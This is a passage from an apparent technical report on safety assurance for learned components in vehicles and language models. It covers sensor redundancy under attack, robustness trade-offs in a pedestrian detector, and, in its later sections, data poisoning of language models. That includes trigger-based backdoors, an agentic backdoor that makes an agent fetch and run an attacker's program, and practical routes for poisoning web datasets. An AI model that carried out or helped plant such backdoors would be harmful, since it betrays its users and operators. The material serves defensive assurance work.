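The covariance can be negative. Suppose the camera has difficulty only at night and the lidar only in heavy spray, that each condition occurs in 2 per cent of driving, and that each sensor fails half the time in its difficult condition. If heavy spray never occurs at night, the sensors never fail together, whereas independence predicts joint failure on 0.01 per cent of inputs. If a tenth of each sensor's difficult inputs are also difficult for the other, they fail together on 0.2 per cent × 0.25, or 0.05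 per cent, of inputs, which is five times the rate that independence predicts.

These figures are averages over ordinary driving. An attacker who can arrange for heavy spray at night raises the joint failure rate from 0.05 to 25 per cent. An attacker who finds a single object that this particular camera and lidar both miss can put it on the road every day. A manufacturer could record a year of driving and correctly find a negative covariance, but this would not support any claim about the altered cone.

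Littlewood and colleagues accept that different physics reduces the chance that two sensors break down together, but point out that it does not make design faults in the software behind them independent. They ask for positive evidence of low correlation, which is hard to get where the required failure rate is extremely low. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at that level. The reduction from three million tests to a few thousand therefore depends on an assumption that the smaller number of tests cannot check.

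### Transferability

Because of transferability, an attacker who has studied only one of two networks may still fool both. Researchers have proposed several causes.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the changes that fool a model form a continuous region with about 25 dimensions, and that the regions for two different models overlap substantially. It also finds that the models' decision boundaries, where the answer switches from one class to another, lie close together. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) identifies two main factors that affect transfer, the target model's inherent vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute model the attacker uses to prepare the attack. The survey *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) concludes that different learning methods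 arrive at similar representations of their inputs, and that models relying on distinct, robust features would not share adversarial examples.

These explanations are compatible, and they suggest that a second network trained on the same photographs adds little protection. Transfer is not inevitable, however, and Tramèr and colleagues construct cases in which it does not occur. Most of this research concerns models that receive the same kind of input. A lidar network does not take photographs as input, so only a physical change can carry over from one sensor to the other.

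Attacks that transfer from one component to another weaken a redundancy claim. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack on the first component succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 40 per cent of the successful attacks also fool the second. Both then fail in 0.90 × 0.40, or 36 per cent, of attacks. If the second component misses 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, a manufacturer who assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate of 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9 per cent. The true rate is 40 times as high. Even if only 5 per cent of the successful attacks transferred, the joint rate would be 4.5 per cent, five times the manufacturer's figure.

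### Attacking all components at once

The 36 per cent figure is for an attacker who does not try to fool the second component. An attacker who knows both components can search for an input that fools them at once, as Cao and colleagues did.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) shows that adaptive attacks can beat three combinations of defences for image classifiers with small changes to the images. The first combination compares the classifier's answers on the original image and on simplified copies with fewer colours or less detail. The second takes a vote among a general classifier and specialists for particular classes. The third uses three unrelated detectors and rejects an image if any of them flags it.

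The combinations forced the attacker to make somewhat larger changes. Beating the specialists took a change 81 per cent larger than beating a single classifier. Beating the three detectors took a change 60 per cent larger than fooling the unprotected network, but it was still invisible. These percentages are rough, because the search doesn't always find the smallest change. On colour photographs, for example, the change it found against the combination of simplified copies was smaller than the one it found against colour reduction alone.

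He and colleagues also measured transfer between the three detectors. Images made to fool one detector fooled another between 18 and 96 per cent of the time, depending on the pair and the direction. The joint attack fooled all three detectors, including the pair with the 18 per cent rate. So although a high transfer rate is good evidence against a redundancy claim, a low rate is only weak evidence for one, because it measures attacks that were not aimed at the second component.

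*ATHENA* (2020) proposes using many more components. It trains each classifier on images transformed in a different way and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. It argues that a large and varied set of transformations can cover every kind of attack, while two or three cannot. Using more classifiers may well increase the effort an attack takes, but testers would have to attack the whole set at once to support a claim of protection.

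### Evidence for a redundancy claim

How much protection a camera and lidar provide together depends on how the car combines them. If it brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle, an attacker has to fool both to hide a real object but only one to create a false one. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, the attacker has to fool both to create a false object but only one to hide a real one. Because neither rule protects against both attacks, the assurance case should state which attack the redundancy is meant to stop and treat the other as a separate threat that needs its own evidence.

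The notes *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, or TIGARS, describe this difficulty in a modified golf cart that measures distances with both a lidar and a stereo camera. With only two measurements, there is no majority when they disagree. The designers chose to trust the lidar more and use the camera as a check, which they acknowledge weakens the benefit of having both. The notes still call diversity a sound principle and recommend sensors from different manufacturers, varied training data and different development tools. But they warn that every addition brings complexity and gives attackers more to attack, and that nobody should assume failures are independent.

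Camera and lidar rely on different physical principles, which supports a limited claim. If the threat model covers only attackers who change colours with stickers or paint, a lidar that measures shape protects obstacle detection well. It is much less useful for telling apart traffic signs of the same shape. For that task, a map that lists the stop signs may be a better second source, because someone with stickers at the roadside cannot alter it.

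A simple monitor that involves no learning can also help. The altered cone was still a solid object that reflected laser light, and the lidar's network failed because it did not recognise the resulting points as an obstacle. A hand-written rule could make the car slow down whenever enough laser points appear above the road surface in its lane, regardless of the network's output. Engineers can state such a rule exactly and test it thoroughly. The TIGARS recommendations include safety monitors of this kind as a way to reduce the trust needed in learned components. However, spray or a drifting plastic bag may trigger the rule, and an attacker who can add or remove laser points could defeat it. The manufacturer should not assume that an existing emergency brake will be enough. Cao and colleagues cite a study in which the automatic brakes of popular cars failed to prevent a crash 60 per cent of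 the time.

The most direct evidence is the joint failure rate under a joint attack. Testers who know both networks and the rule that combines them should search for objects that defeat the combined system, then count the approaches in which the real car fails to stop, as for the doctored stop signs. The fault tree should use the resulting rate as a single number for the pair, instead of multiplying two separate rates. This rate is also the value of *s* in the previous section's formula for mixed traffic. Fifty-nine approaches without a failure would again put the rate below 5 per cent, here for the worst object the testers could find. That bound is far above one in a million, but it doesn't assume that the sensors fail independently.

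This number can go out of date when the manufacturer retrains either network. The TIGARS researchers retrained a network that detects attacks in computer traffic, and its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent on 170,603 test cases, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. If retraining a camera network had a similar effect, some of the new errors might be on objects that the lidar misses and the camera used to detect. The pair would then become less safe even though the camera's average accuracy improved. The TIGARS researchers had not studied whether this happens in vehicles, but they found nothing to rule it out. A manufacturer should therefore repeat the joint test after each retraining, even if the retrained network scores better on its own.

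## The accuracy cost of robustness in a pedestrian detector

Retraining a network to resist attacks usually makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. In a pedestrian detector, this security measure can therefore cause accidents even when nobody is attacking the system. The severity of the problem depends on how much accuracy loss the safety requirements allow, and few manufacturers publish their requirements. SMIRK, a research system for emergency braking, has a complete public safety case.

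### SMIRK and the AMLAS method

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a demonstrator that runs only in a driving simulator. When its radar reports an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the detection passes this check and a few hand-written rules. The setting is a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h.

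The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring learned components. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide the work into six stages, each of which produces one part of the argument:

1. Scoping: decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet, and in what environment.
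2. Requirements: translate these into measurable limits on performance and robustness.
3. Data: collect relevant, complete, accurate and balanced data, and keep the data for final verification separate.
4. Learning: train candidate models, choose one and log the reasons.
5. Verification: have people outside the development team test the chosen model on the separate data.
6. Deployment: check that the component still meets its requirements inside the system, and monitor it in use.

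Borg and colleagues identified two hazards. The system may miss a pedestrian, which could well be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It may also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The table shows the main limits they set and the results on the verification images.

| Share of images or sequences | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
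|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | at most 1% (3% in the results) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Even without an attacker, SMIRK's safety case accepts more missed pedestrians in exchange for fewer false detections. The detector alone makes too many false detections. Adding the anomaly detector solves that problem but raises the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. For the last row, the written requirement allows two or more misses in 1 per cent of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3 per cent. SMIRK meets the 3 per cent limit but not the 1 per cent limit, so an assessor would have to ask which one the team meant.

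Across all distances, about 92 per cent of the extra misses involved one simulated figure, a male construction worker. The men in the training data wore casual or business clothes, so the anomaly detector probably rejected him because he looked unfamiliar.

### Adding a claim about attacks

Borg and colleagues exclude deliberate attacks and give security a low priority because they follow ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard that covers foreseeable misuse but not attacks. Their robustness requirements concern a pedestrian's pose, size and appearance. Paterson and colleagues use "robustness" in the same way, with rain, fog, glare and damaged signs as examples. A reader who finds "robustness requirements satisfied" in such an assurance case could easily assume that it covers attacks.

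*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) presents printed patches that blend in with clothing and hide the wearer from several detectors. Other attacks try to cause needless stops. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), simulated pedestrians carry patches meant to make SimLingo, a driving agent, report a stop sign. SimLingo reported about 18 stop signs per run on average with a patch in view, compared with six when no pedestrians were in sight. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo whose stated context is that pedestrians behave randomly, an assumption that people carrying such patches break.

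Once SMIRK's anomaly detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object in all later images. An attacker might therefore be able to prevent emergency braking altogether by making a pedestrian look unfamiliar in just one image.

A security claim for SMIRK might be that the system misses a person within 50 metres in at most 20 per cent of images (an invented figure), even if that person wears a pattern designed by someone who knows both networks. This would be in addition to the claims about missed pedestrians and ghost braking, and ghost braking would need a similar security claim.

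Adversarial training is the obvious way to meet the new claim, but it can make the system fail the old ones. The detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and Borg and colleagues set the threshold at 0.448 to keep false detections within their limit on the development data. Adversarial training usually makes a detector worse at separating pedestrians from other objects. Raising the threshold to keep false detections rare then makes the system miss more pedestrians, while lowering it to keep misses rare increases ghost braking. If adversarial training added five percentage points to the miss rate within 50 metres, the rate would rise from 3.2 to 8.2 per cent, above the limit of 7. Removing the anomaly detector would bring the rate back under the limit, but the system would again make too many false detections.

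### Measured costs

In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, Li, Chen and Hu (2023) measured how much accuracy a common detector, Faster R-CNN, loses when it is made robust. They used photographs with 20 kinds of object and allowed attacks to change each pixel by up to eight grey levels. The scores are average precision, which combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are right.

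| Training | Ordinary images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial, starting from an ordinary image network | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Adversarial, starting from an adversarially trained image network | 69.7 | 32.2 |

The better method still loses about 11 points on ordinary images. Another method, AARD, had seemed to avoid this loss. On an older detector it kept 75.4 of 76.2 points on ordinary images and reportedly scored 41.5 under attack. When Li and colleagues ran the attack with smaller steps, the score under attack fell to 0.7. An assessor should therefore be suspicious of a defence that appears to lose no accuracy. These scores don't translate directly into missed pedestrians, and the attacks were faint changes to the whole picture, not printed clothing.

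Making classifiers of small images robust now reduces their accuracy on ordinary images much less than it once did. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 94.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary images, 82.6 per cent under changes of two grey levels and 48.3 per cent under changes of eight. Robey and colleagues' adversarially trained network had about the same accuracy under attack but was about ten points less accurate on ordinary images, although the two tests are not strictly comparable.

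Place recognition, in which a network matches a photograph to a known location, shows how much the training method matters. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) limits the loss of ordinary accuracy to five points. Within that limit, its method raises accuracy under attack from zero to 47.3 per cent on one model and 55.3 per cent on another. Plain adversarial training exceeds the limit from the start, and achieves higher accuracy under attack than the new method only when it loses 13 to 14 points of ordinary accuracy.

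### Whether the cost is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a case in which every classifier must trade accuracy against robustness. Each input has a label, +1 or −1, and one strong feature that matches the label 95 per cent of the time. It also has many weak features, say 10,000, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely helps predict the label, but averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the average has the same sign as the label 99.9 per cent of the time.

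An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 on the right side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. A classifier that relies on that average is then almost always wrong. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so the shift is too small to change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack.

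Combining the features does not help. Suppose the strong feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. In ordinary use this nearly always means the strong feature is wrong, so an accurate classifier outputs −1. But an attack on an input labelled +1 produces the same combination, and then −1 is wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove that accuracy under attack can be at most 19 times the error rate on ordinary inputs, regardless of the amount of training data. A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy therefore gets at most 19 per cent under attack, and one with 96 per cent gets at most 76 per cent.

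*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) splits a model's error under attack into natural error and boundary error. Natural error is the share of inputs the model misclassifies without an attack. Boundary error is the share of inputs it classifies correctly but that are so close to the decision boundary that a permitted change causes a misclassification. The paper's training method, TRADES, has one term for ordinary accuracy and another that pushes the boundary away from the data. Developers balance the two kinds of error by choosing the relative weight of these terms.

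The main reply is that real images may not resemble the constructed case. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that if inputs from different classes lie far enough apart, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust within a corresponding distance. Roughly, it assigns each input to the nearer class. The condition is plausible for pedestrians and traffic cones, whose pictures differ by much more than a few grey levels. But the proof does not show how to learn such a classifier from a limited number of pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) finds that the difficulty is in learning robust classifiers that also work on new data, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal.

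The detector results fit this reply, since starting from a network that had been through adversarial training on a much larger dataset halved the loss of accuracy. The trade-off for pedestrians is therefore probably due more to current data and methods than to a fundamental limit. But *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off as hard to handle, and an assurance case has to use the accuracy loss measured on the detector the manufacturer will install.

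### A break-even calculation

Raff and colleagues' break-even rule assumes that a hardened model is as accurate under attack as in ordinary use. Hardened detectors fall well short of that, so suppose instead that hardening costs *z* points of accuracy on ordinary inputs and gains *g* points on attacked ones. If attackers tamper with a share *a* of all inputs, hardening reduces the total number of errors when *ag* is greater than (1 − *a*)*z*, which means

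*a* > *z*/(*z* + *g*).

If hardening lowers accuracy by 5 points without an attack and raises it by 60 points under attack, it breaks even when 5/65, or 7.7 per cent, of encounters involve an attack. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, hardening would then prevent about 46 misses in the 77 with an attack and cause about 46 in the other 923. If we treat the detector scores above as if they were shares of correct answers, the better method breaks even when about 25 per cent of encounters involve an attack, and the older one at about 54 per cent.

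No ordinary road has that many attacks. If attackers tamper with one encounter in 1,000, hardening prevents 600 misses per million encounters and causes almost 50,000. By this calculation, a manufacturer should not harden the detector.

The average is a poor guide, though. As with doctored signs, *a* may rise once a working pattern circulates, and hardening might have prevented that. Attackers may also switch to a kind of change the training did not cover, in which case *g* could fall almost to zero while *z* stays the same.

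Attacks cluster in particular places. Hardening a detector against them can lower its detection rate mainly for certain groups of pedestrians, as the construction worker example shows. If eight kinds of pedestrian are equally common and a five-point drop in the overall detection rate comes entirely from one of them, the detector's miss rate for that group rises by 40 percentage points.

Raff and colleagues allow for more harmful errors, and this formula can do the same. If a miss under attack does *k* times as much harm as an ordinary one, the break-even share is *z*/(*z* + *kg*). Setting *k* = 10 lowers it from 7.7 to 0.8 per cent. A miss might be that much more harmful if the attacker chose a place where the driver has no time to react. Ghost braking needs its own weight because the driver can't correct it. Nobody can measure these weights precisely, so a manufacturer could get almost any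 answer by adjusting them.

### Ways to limit the cost

The simplest remedy is to make separate claims about ordinary use and attacks, each with its own limits, so that a gain under attack cannot compensate for a breach in ordinary use. SMIRK would keep its current limits on misses and false detections, and the team would choose the most attack-resistant model that meets them. The place recognition study selects its models this way. If no model meets both the ordinary limits and the security claim, the manufacturer has to change the system, restrict where it operates or have someone openly accept the remaining risk.

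Another option is to harden the detector only in vehicles that are more exposed to attack. A shuttle that drives the same city route every day gives attackers more opportunity to practise than a car on SMIRK's empty country roads, so the shuttle could use a hardened model. This works best when each vehicle has one fixed model. If a car switches between models according to its location, an attacker can wait where the weaker model is active or falsify the location signal.

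Mixing two models can reduce the accuracy that classifiers lose when they are made robust. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines the outputs of an accurate model and a robust one, after adjusting the robust model's confidence so that this model has more influence when it is likely to be right. The mixture's accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 95.2 per cent on ordinary images and 69.7 per cent under attack. On ImageNet, the figures are 81.5 and 58.5 per cent. But the CIFAR-10 mixture has about 500 million parameters, compared with 7.5 million in SMIRK's detector, and it only classifies images, while a detector must also locate objects in them. A car maker would need to show that a mixed detector runs fast enough and withstands an attack on both models at once.

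A manufacturer can also leave the detector unchanged and filter its input. *PatchBlock* (2026) is designed to neutralise patches before the image reaches a person detector, and is light enough to run on small onboard computers. But a filter can reduce accuracy if the network behind it was not trained on filtered images. When Saxena and colleagues put the original PatchCleanser in front of an ordinary traffic sign classifier, accuracy on signs with an adversarial patch fell from 76.6 to 74.6 per cent. Training the classifier on masked signs raised it to 85.7 per cent. The patches in that test targeted the undefended classifier, so an attacker who knew about the filter might do better. SMIRK's anomaly detector also filters input, and its extra misses show that filtering can reduce accuracy too.

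For SMIRK, separate limits combined with an input filter seem the best starting point, because they leave the existing evidence about the detector mostly usable. The team would still have to repeat the ordinary tests with the filter in place.

### Who decides, and where the argument records it

A developer may set the balance between accuracy and robustness simply by choosing a weight in the training formula. Borg and colleagues warn of a similar problem in ordinary development, where the score used to pick the best model contains essential trade-offs that the whole team has to agree on. When attacks are also considered, the decision should be made at a higher level. As with the sign reader, the limit on ordinary misses should come from outside the company, for example from a regulator. Within that limit, the manufacturer's safety and security engineers can propose a balance together, and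 a named senior person should accept the remaining risk.

Developers can record the trade-off in the AMLAS model development log, where they justify their choice of model. When several models meet all the requirements, Paterson and colleagues suggest plotting their misses against their false detections and choosing one for which neither can be reduced without increasing the other. A manufacturer could add misses under attack as a third measure and list all three figures for the rejected models, so that an assessor can compare them with the chosen one. The entry should also break down the misses without an attack by type of pedestrian. It should describe the attack in full, because Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how a model performs against real adversaries.

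The team should set the limits in the second stage, before training a model. In the GSN diagram, the claims about ordinary use and about attacks would be separate goals under the same parent. The threat model would be context for the attack goal, and a justification for the two limits would appear beside the goals. If the team later relaxes a limit, as may have happened with SMIRK's sequences of five images, the diagram should show the old value, the new value and the reason for the change.

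## 250 poisoned documents and the claim that training data is clean

The data branch of the argument has to show that nobody corrupted what the model learned. This is especially hard for large language models, which learn from more web text than anyone could read. An experiment published in October 2025 is strong evidence against an argument their developers might make instead, that any one attacker could control only a tiny share of the text and the rest would outweigh it.

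### The experiment

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They followed a common rule of about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models.

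The attack aimed to make models write gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which measures how unpredictable a text is. When the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the text was visibly degraded.

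The attack raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's usual training text and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, but this twentyfold difference had little effect on the result.

The same pattern appeared with other behaviours. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained the finished model further) to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to work more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

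The figure of 250 applies only to one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, and today's leading models are far larger. Anthropic, which took part in the research, describes the backdoors as simple ones "designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller test, they took a model that switched to German after a trigger and trained it on 2,000 German questions with English answers. The attack then almost never worked. But this training targeted the planted behaviour directly, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted may not have suitable examples.

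### Why a tiny share can be enough

Suppose a developer proves that no attacker controls more than 0.001 per cent of the training text. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, an attacker could still insert about 1,500 poisoned documents of the length used in the experiment, six times as many as the attack needed. In ten trillion tokens, the attacker could insert about 60,000. The same claim offers less protection as the dataset grows. To rule out 250 documents among ten trillion tokens, the developer would have to show that the attacker's share is below about 0.000004 per cent. Nobody has published a test of whether 250 documents are enough at that scale, but a developer who relies on dilution would need evidence that 250 are too few.

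Dilution probably fails partly because larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the extra clean text. It may also fail because the trigger rarely appears in clean text, so that text does little to correct what the model has learned about the trigger.

Dilution does help against a different harm, the loss of a model's general quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured this loss when a share *ε* of the training text is corrupted. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text was roughly *Cε*^*a*, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. A small corrupted share therefore supports the claim that poisoning has not made the model much worse overall, but not the claim that the model has no backdoor.

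### Extensions from 2026

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor and tested whether it survives later training. It was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer.

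The most effective trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such a path could occur in an ordinary request on that company's machines. With 0.1 per cent of the text poisoned, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The figures for the smaller models were 51.9 and 13.1 per cent. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary benchmarks.

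At that rate, the attacker needs about 500,000 documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents, with a trigger made of rare characters. The 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of requests, again counting a request as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. This was a single run, but it suggests that a complex behaviour needs far more than 250 documents if it has to survive later training. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the study does not test whether the required number stays constant as the data grows.

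*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) studied poison placed in public web discussions to make models favour one answer over another without a trigger. Instruction training removed more of the effect in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while those with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 per cent. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the attack surviving best in their largest model. The trigger may explain the difference, since ordinary instruction data can correct a general preference but rarely contains the situation that sets off a backdoor.

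### How an attacker gets into the data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, found two weaknesses in the way developers collect web data.

Large image datasets are often published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and anyone who buys such a domain can serve different pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. In 2023, it cost at most 60 dollars a year to control 0.01 per cent of the roughly 400 million pictures in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. In a private test, Carlini and colleagues replaced only 1,000, and the trained model misclassified a chosen image as they intended 60 per cent of the time. They also bought some expired domains and logged the requests without serving any poisoned pictures. Over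 six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

The other weakness concerns Wikipedia, which many language models learn from. Developers train on periodic snapshots, which can preserve vandalism even though volunteers usually remove it from the site quickly. Because the snapshot program copied articles in a predictable order, an attacker could estimate when it would reach a given article, usually to within about half an hour, and edit the article just before. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that this could poison 6.5 per cent of English articles, although blocks on suspicious accounts would reduce the figure. Even a small fraction of those articles would be far more than 250 documents.

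After the expired-domain attack was reported, six image datasets began publishing a hash of each picture, and a popular download program added an option to check it. For Wikipedia, "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" recommends visiting articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors correct it. The paper estimates that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent. A search of two of the image datasets found no signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack.

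### What provenance and hashes support

If a downloaded picture matches its published hash, it is the same picture the dataset's maintainer hashed. This check stops the attack through expired domains, but, as with hashes of finished models, it doesn't help against poison that was already there when the maintainer computed the hash.

Hash checks also discard much good data. In one dataset of 3.3 million pictures from 2018, 2.9 million were still online five years later, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its images. A comparison that accepts small changes would keep more of them, but attackers can craft pictures that pass it.

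Source records like those ETSI requires are more useful if the developer also lists who could change each source. A company archive that only 20 named employees can change supports a much stronger claim than a public forum does. For open web crawls, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many of those sites, but the rule also removes anything that appears on only one. The developer of a keyboard that learns from updates computed on users' phones may have no original files to check.

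### What filtering supports

Hu and colleagues point out that a filter needs to catch nearly everything. If an attacker plants 250 poisoned documents, a filter that catches 99 per cent of them would leave two or three. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 25,000 and get 250 through. The filter is still useful because it makes the attacker plant a hundred times as many documents, but 25,000 is fewer than the number of pictures that 60 dollars could buy.

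False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. If documents average 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did, 260 billion tokens make about 155 million documents. A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean documents would flag about 1.5 million, too many for people to check. A reviewer who instead read 1,000 documents at random would have about a 1 in 600 chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned ones.

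The 99 per cent figure also depends on which poison the testers used. Random gibberish is probably easy to detect, but Hu and colleagues' most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Filter tests, like tests of any other defence, therefore need to include adaptive attacks.

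### Certified tolerance by voting

Some training methods come with a proof that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change the answer. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into *k* separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the *k* models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's contents, so adding or removing one example changes the training data of only one model, and therefore at most one vote.

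Suppose 100 models classify an image, and 70 vote for "stop sign" and 20 for "speed limit". In the worst case, each poisoned example moves one vote from the first answer to the second. After *r* examples, the count is 70 − *r* to 20 + *r*, so "stop sign" stays ahead as long as

70 − *r* > 20 + *r*, or *r* < 25.

The 25th example ties the vote at 45 each, and a fixed rule breaks the tie. In general, the number of examples the vote tolerates is about half the winner's lead. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, which may affect two models, so the same vote tolerates only about 12 altered examples.

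To tolerate 250 added documents, the winner needs a lead of about 500 votes, which requires at least 500 models even if they all agree. If 80 per cent vote for the winner and 10 per cent for the runner-up, the developer needs more than 700. Dividing 260 billion tokens among 500 models gives each 520 million, enough for only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would replace one 13-billion-parameter model with 500 models that are each one five-hundredth of its size and probably much less capable.

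The proof is also very conservative, because it assumes that a single poisoned document is enough to control a model. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the gibberish behaviour in any model, so a vote would probably withstand far more poison than its certificate guarantees. But an assurance case that relies on this would again depend on evidence from failed attacks.

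The certificate has one advantage over certificates for altered images, because it applies to the picture the car actually receives. If that picture gets 70 votes to 20, and an attacker added fewer than 25 examples to the training data, models trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. A backdoor planted with so few examples therefore can't have caused the answer, even if the sign has a yellow square on it. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this kind of protection assumes the trigger would not also fool models trained on clean data.

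### Results so far

The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The last column shows how many added or removed training images the vote tolerates while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

| Training data | Models | Correct without poisoning | Images tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
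| 39,209 German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Only the digit classifier tolerates more than 250 poisoned examples. Digits are easy enough that a model trained on about 50 of them reads 77 per cent correctly. For signs and photographs, adding models reduces the tolerance, because each model is trained on too few pictures to vote reliably. The sign classifier's accuracy of 89 per cent is also too low for use in a car.

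The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. All the models can then learn general features from all the pictures, and only the labels need to be divided among them. With 400 models, the traffic sign classifier was right 95.8 per cent of the time and tolerated 176 wrong labels. This could suit a manufacturer that takes its own photographs and pays a contractor to label them. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) tightens these certificates by examining how wrong labels would affect each model, instead of assuming that a single wrong label is enough to change its vote. The text that language models first learn from has no separate labels, so this version does not help to protect it.

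Several groups have extended the general method. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines it, and *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) adapts the vote to networks of linked data. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses training methods that limit the influence of any single example, and tests them on digits and CIFAR-10. There may be little room for improvement. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if its unproven conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible tolerance, provided the individual models learn from as little data as possible.

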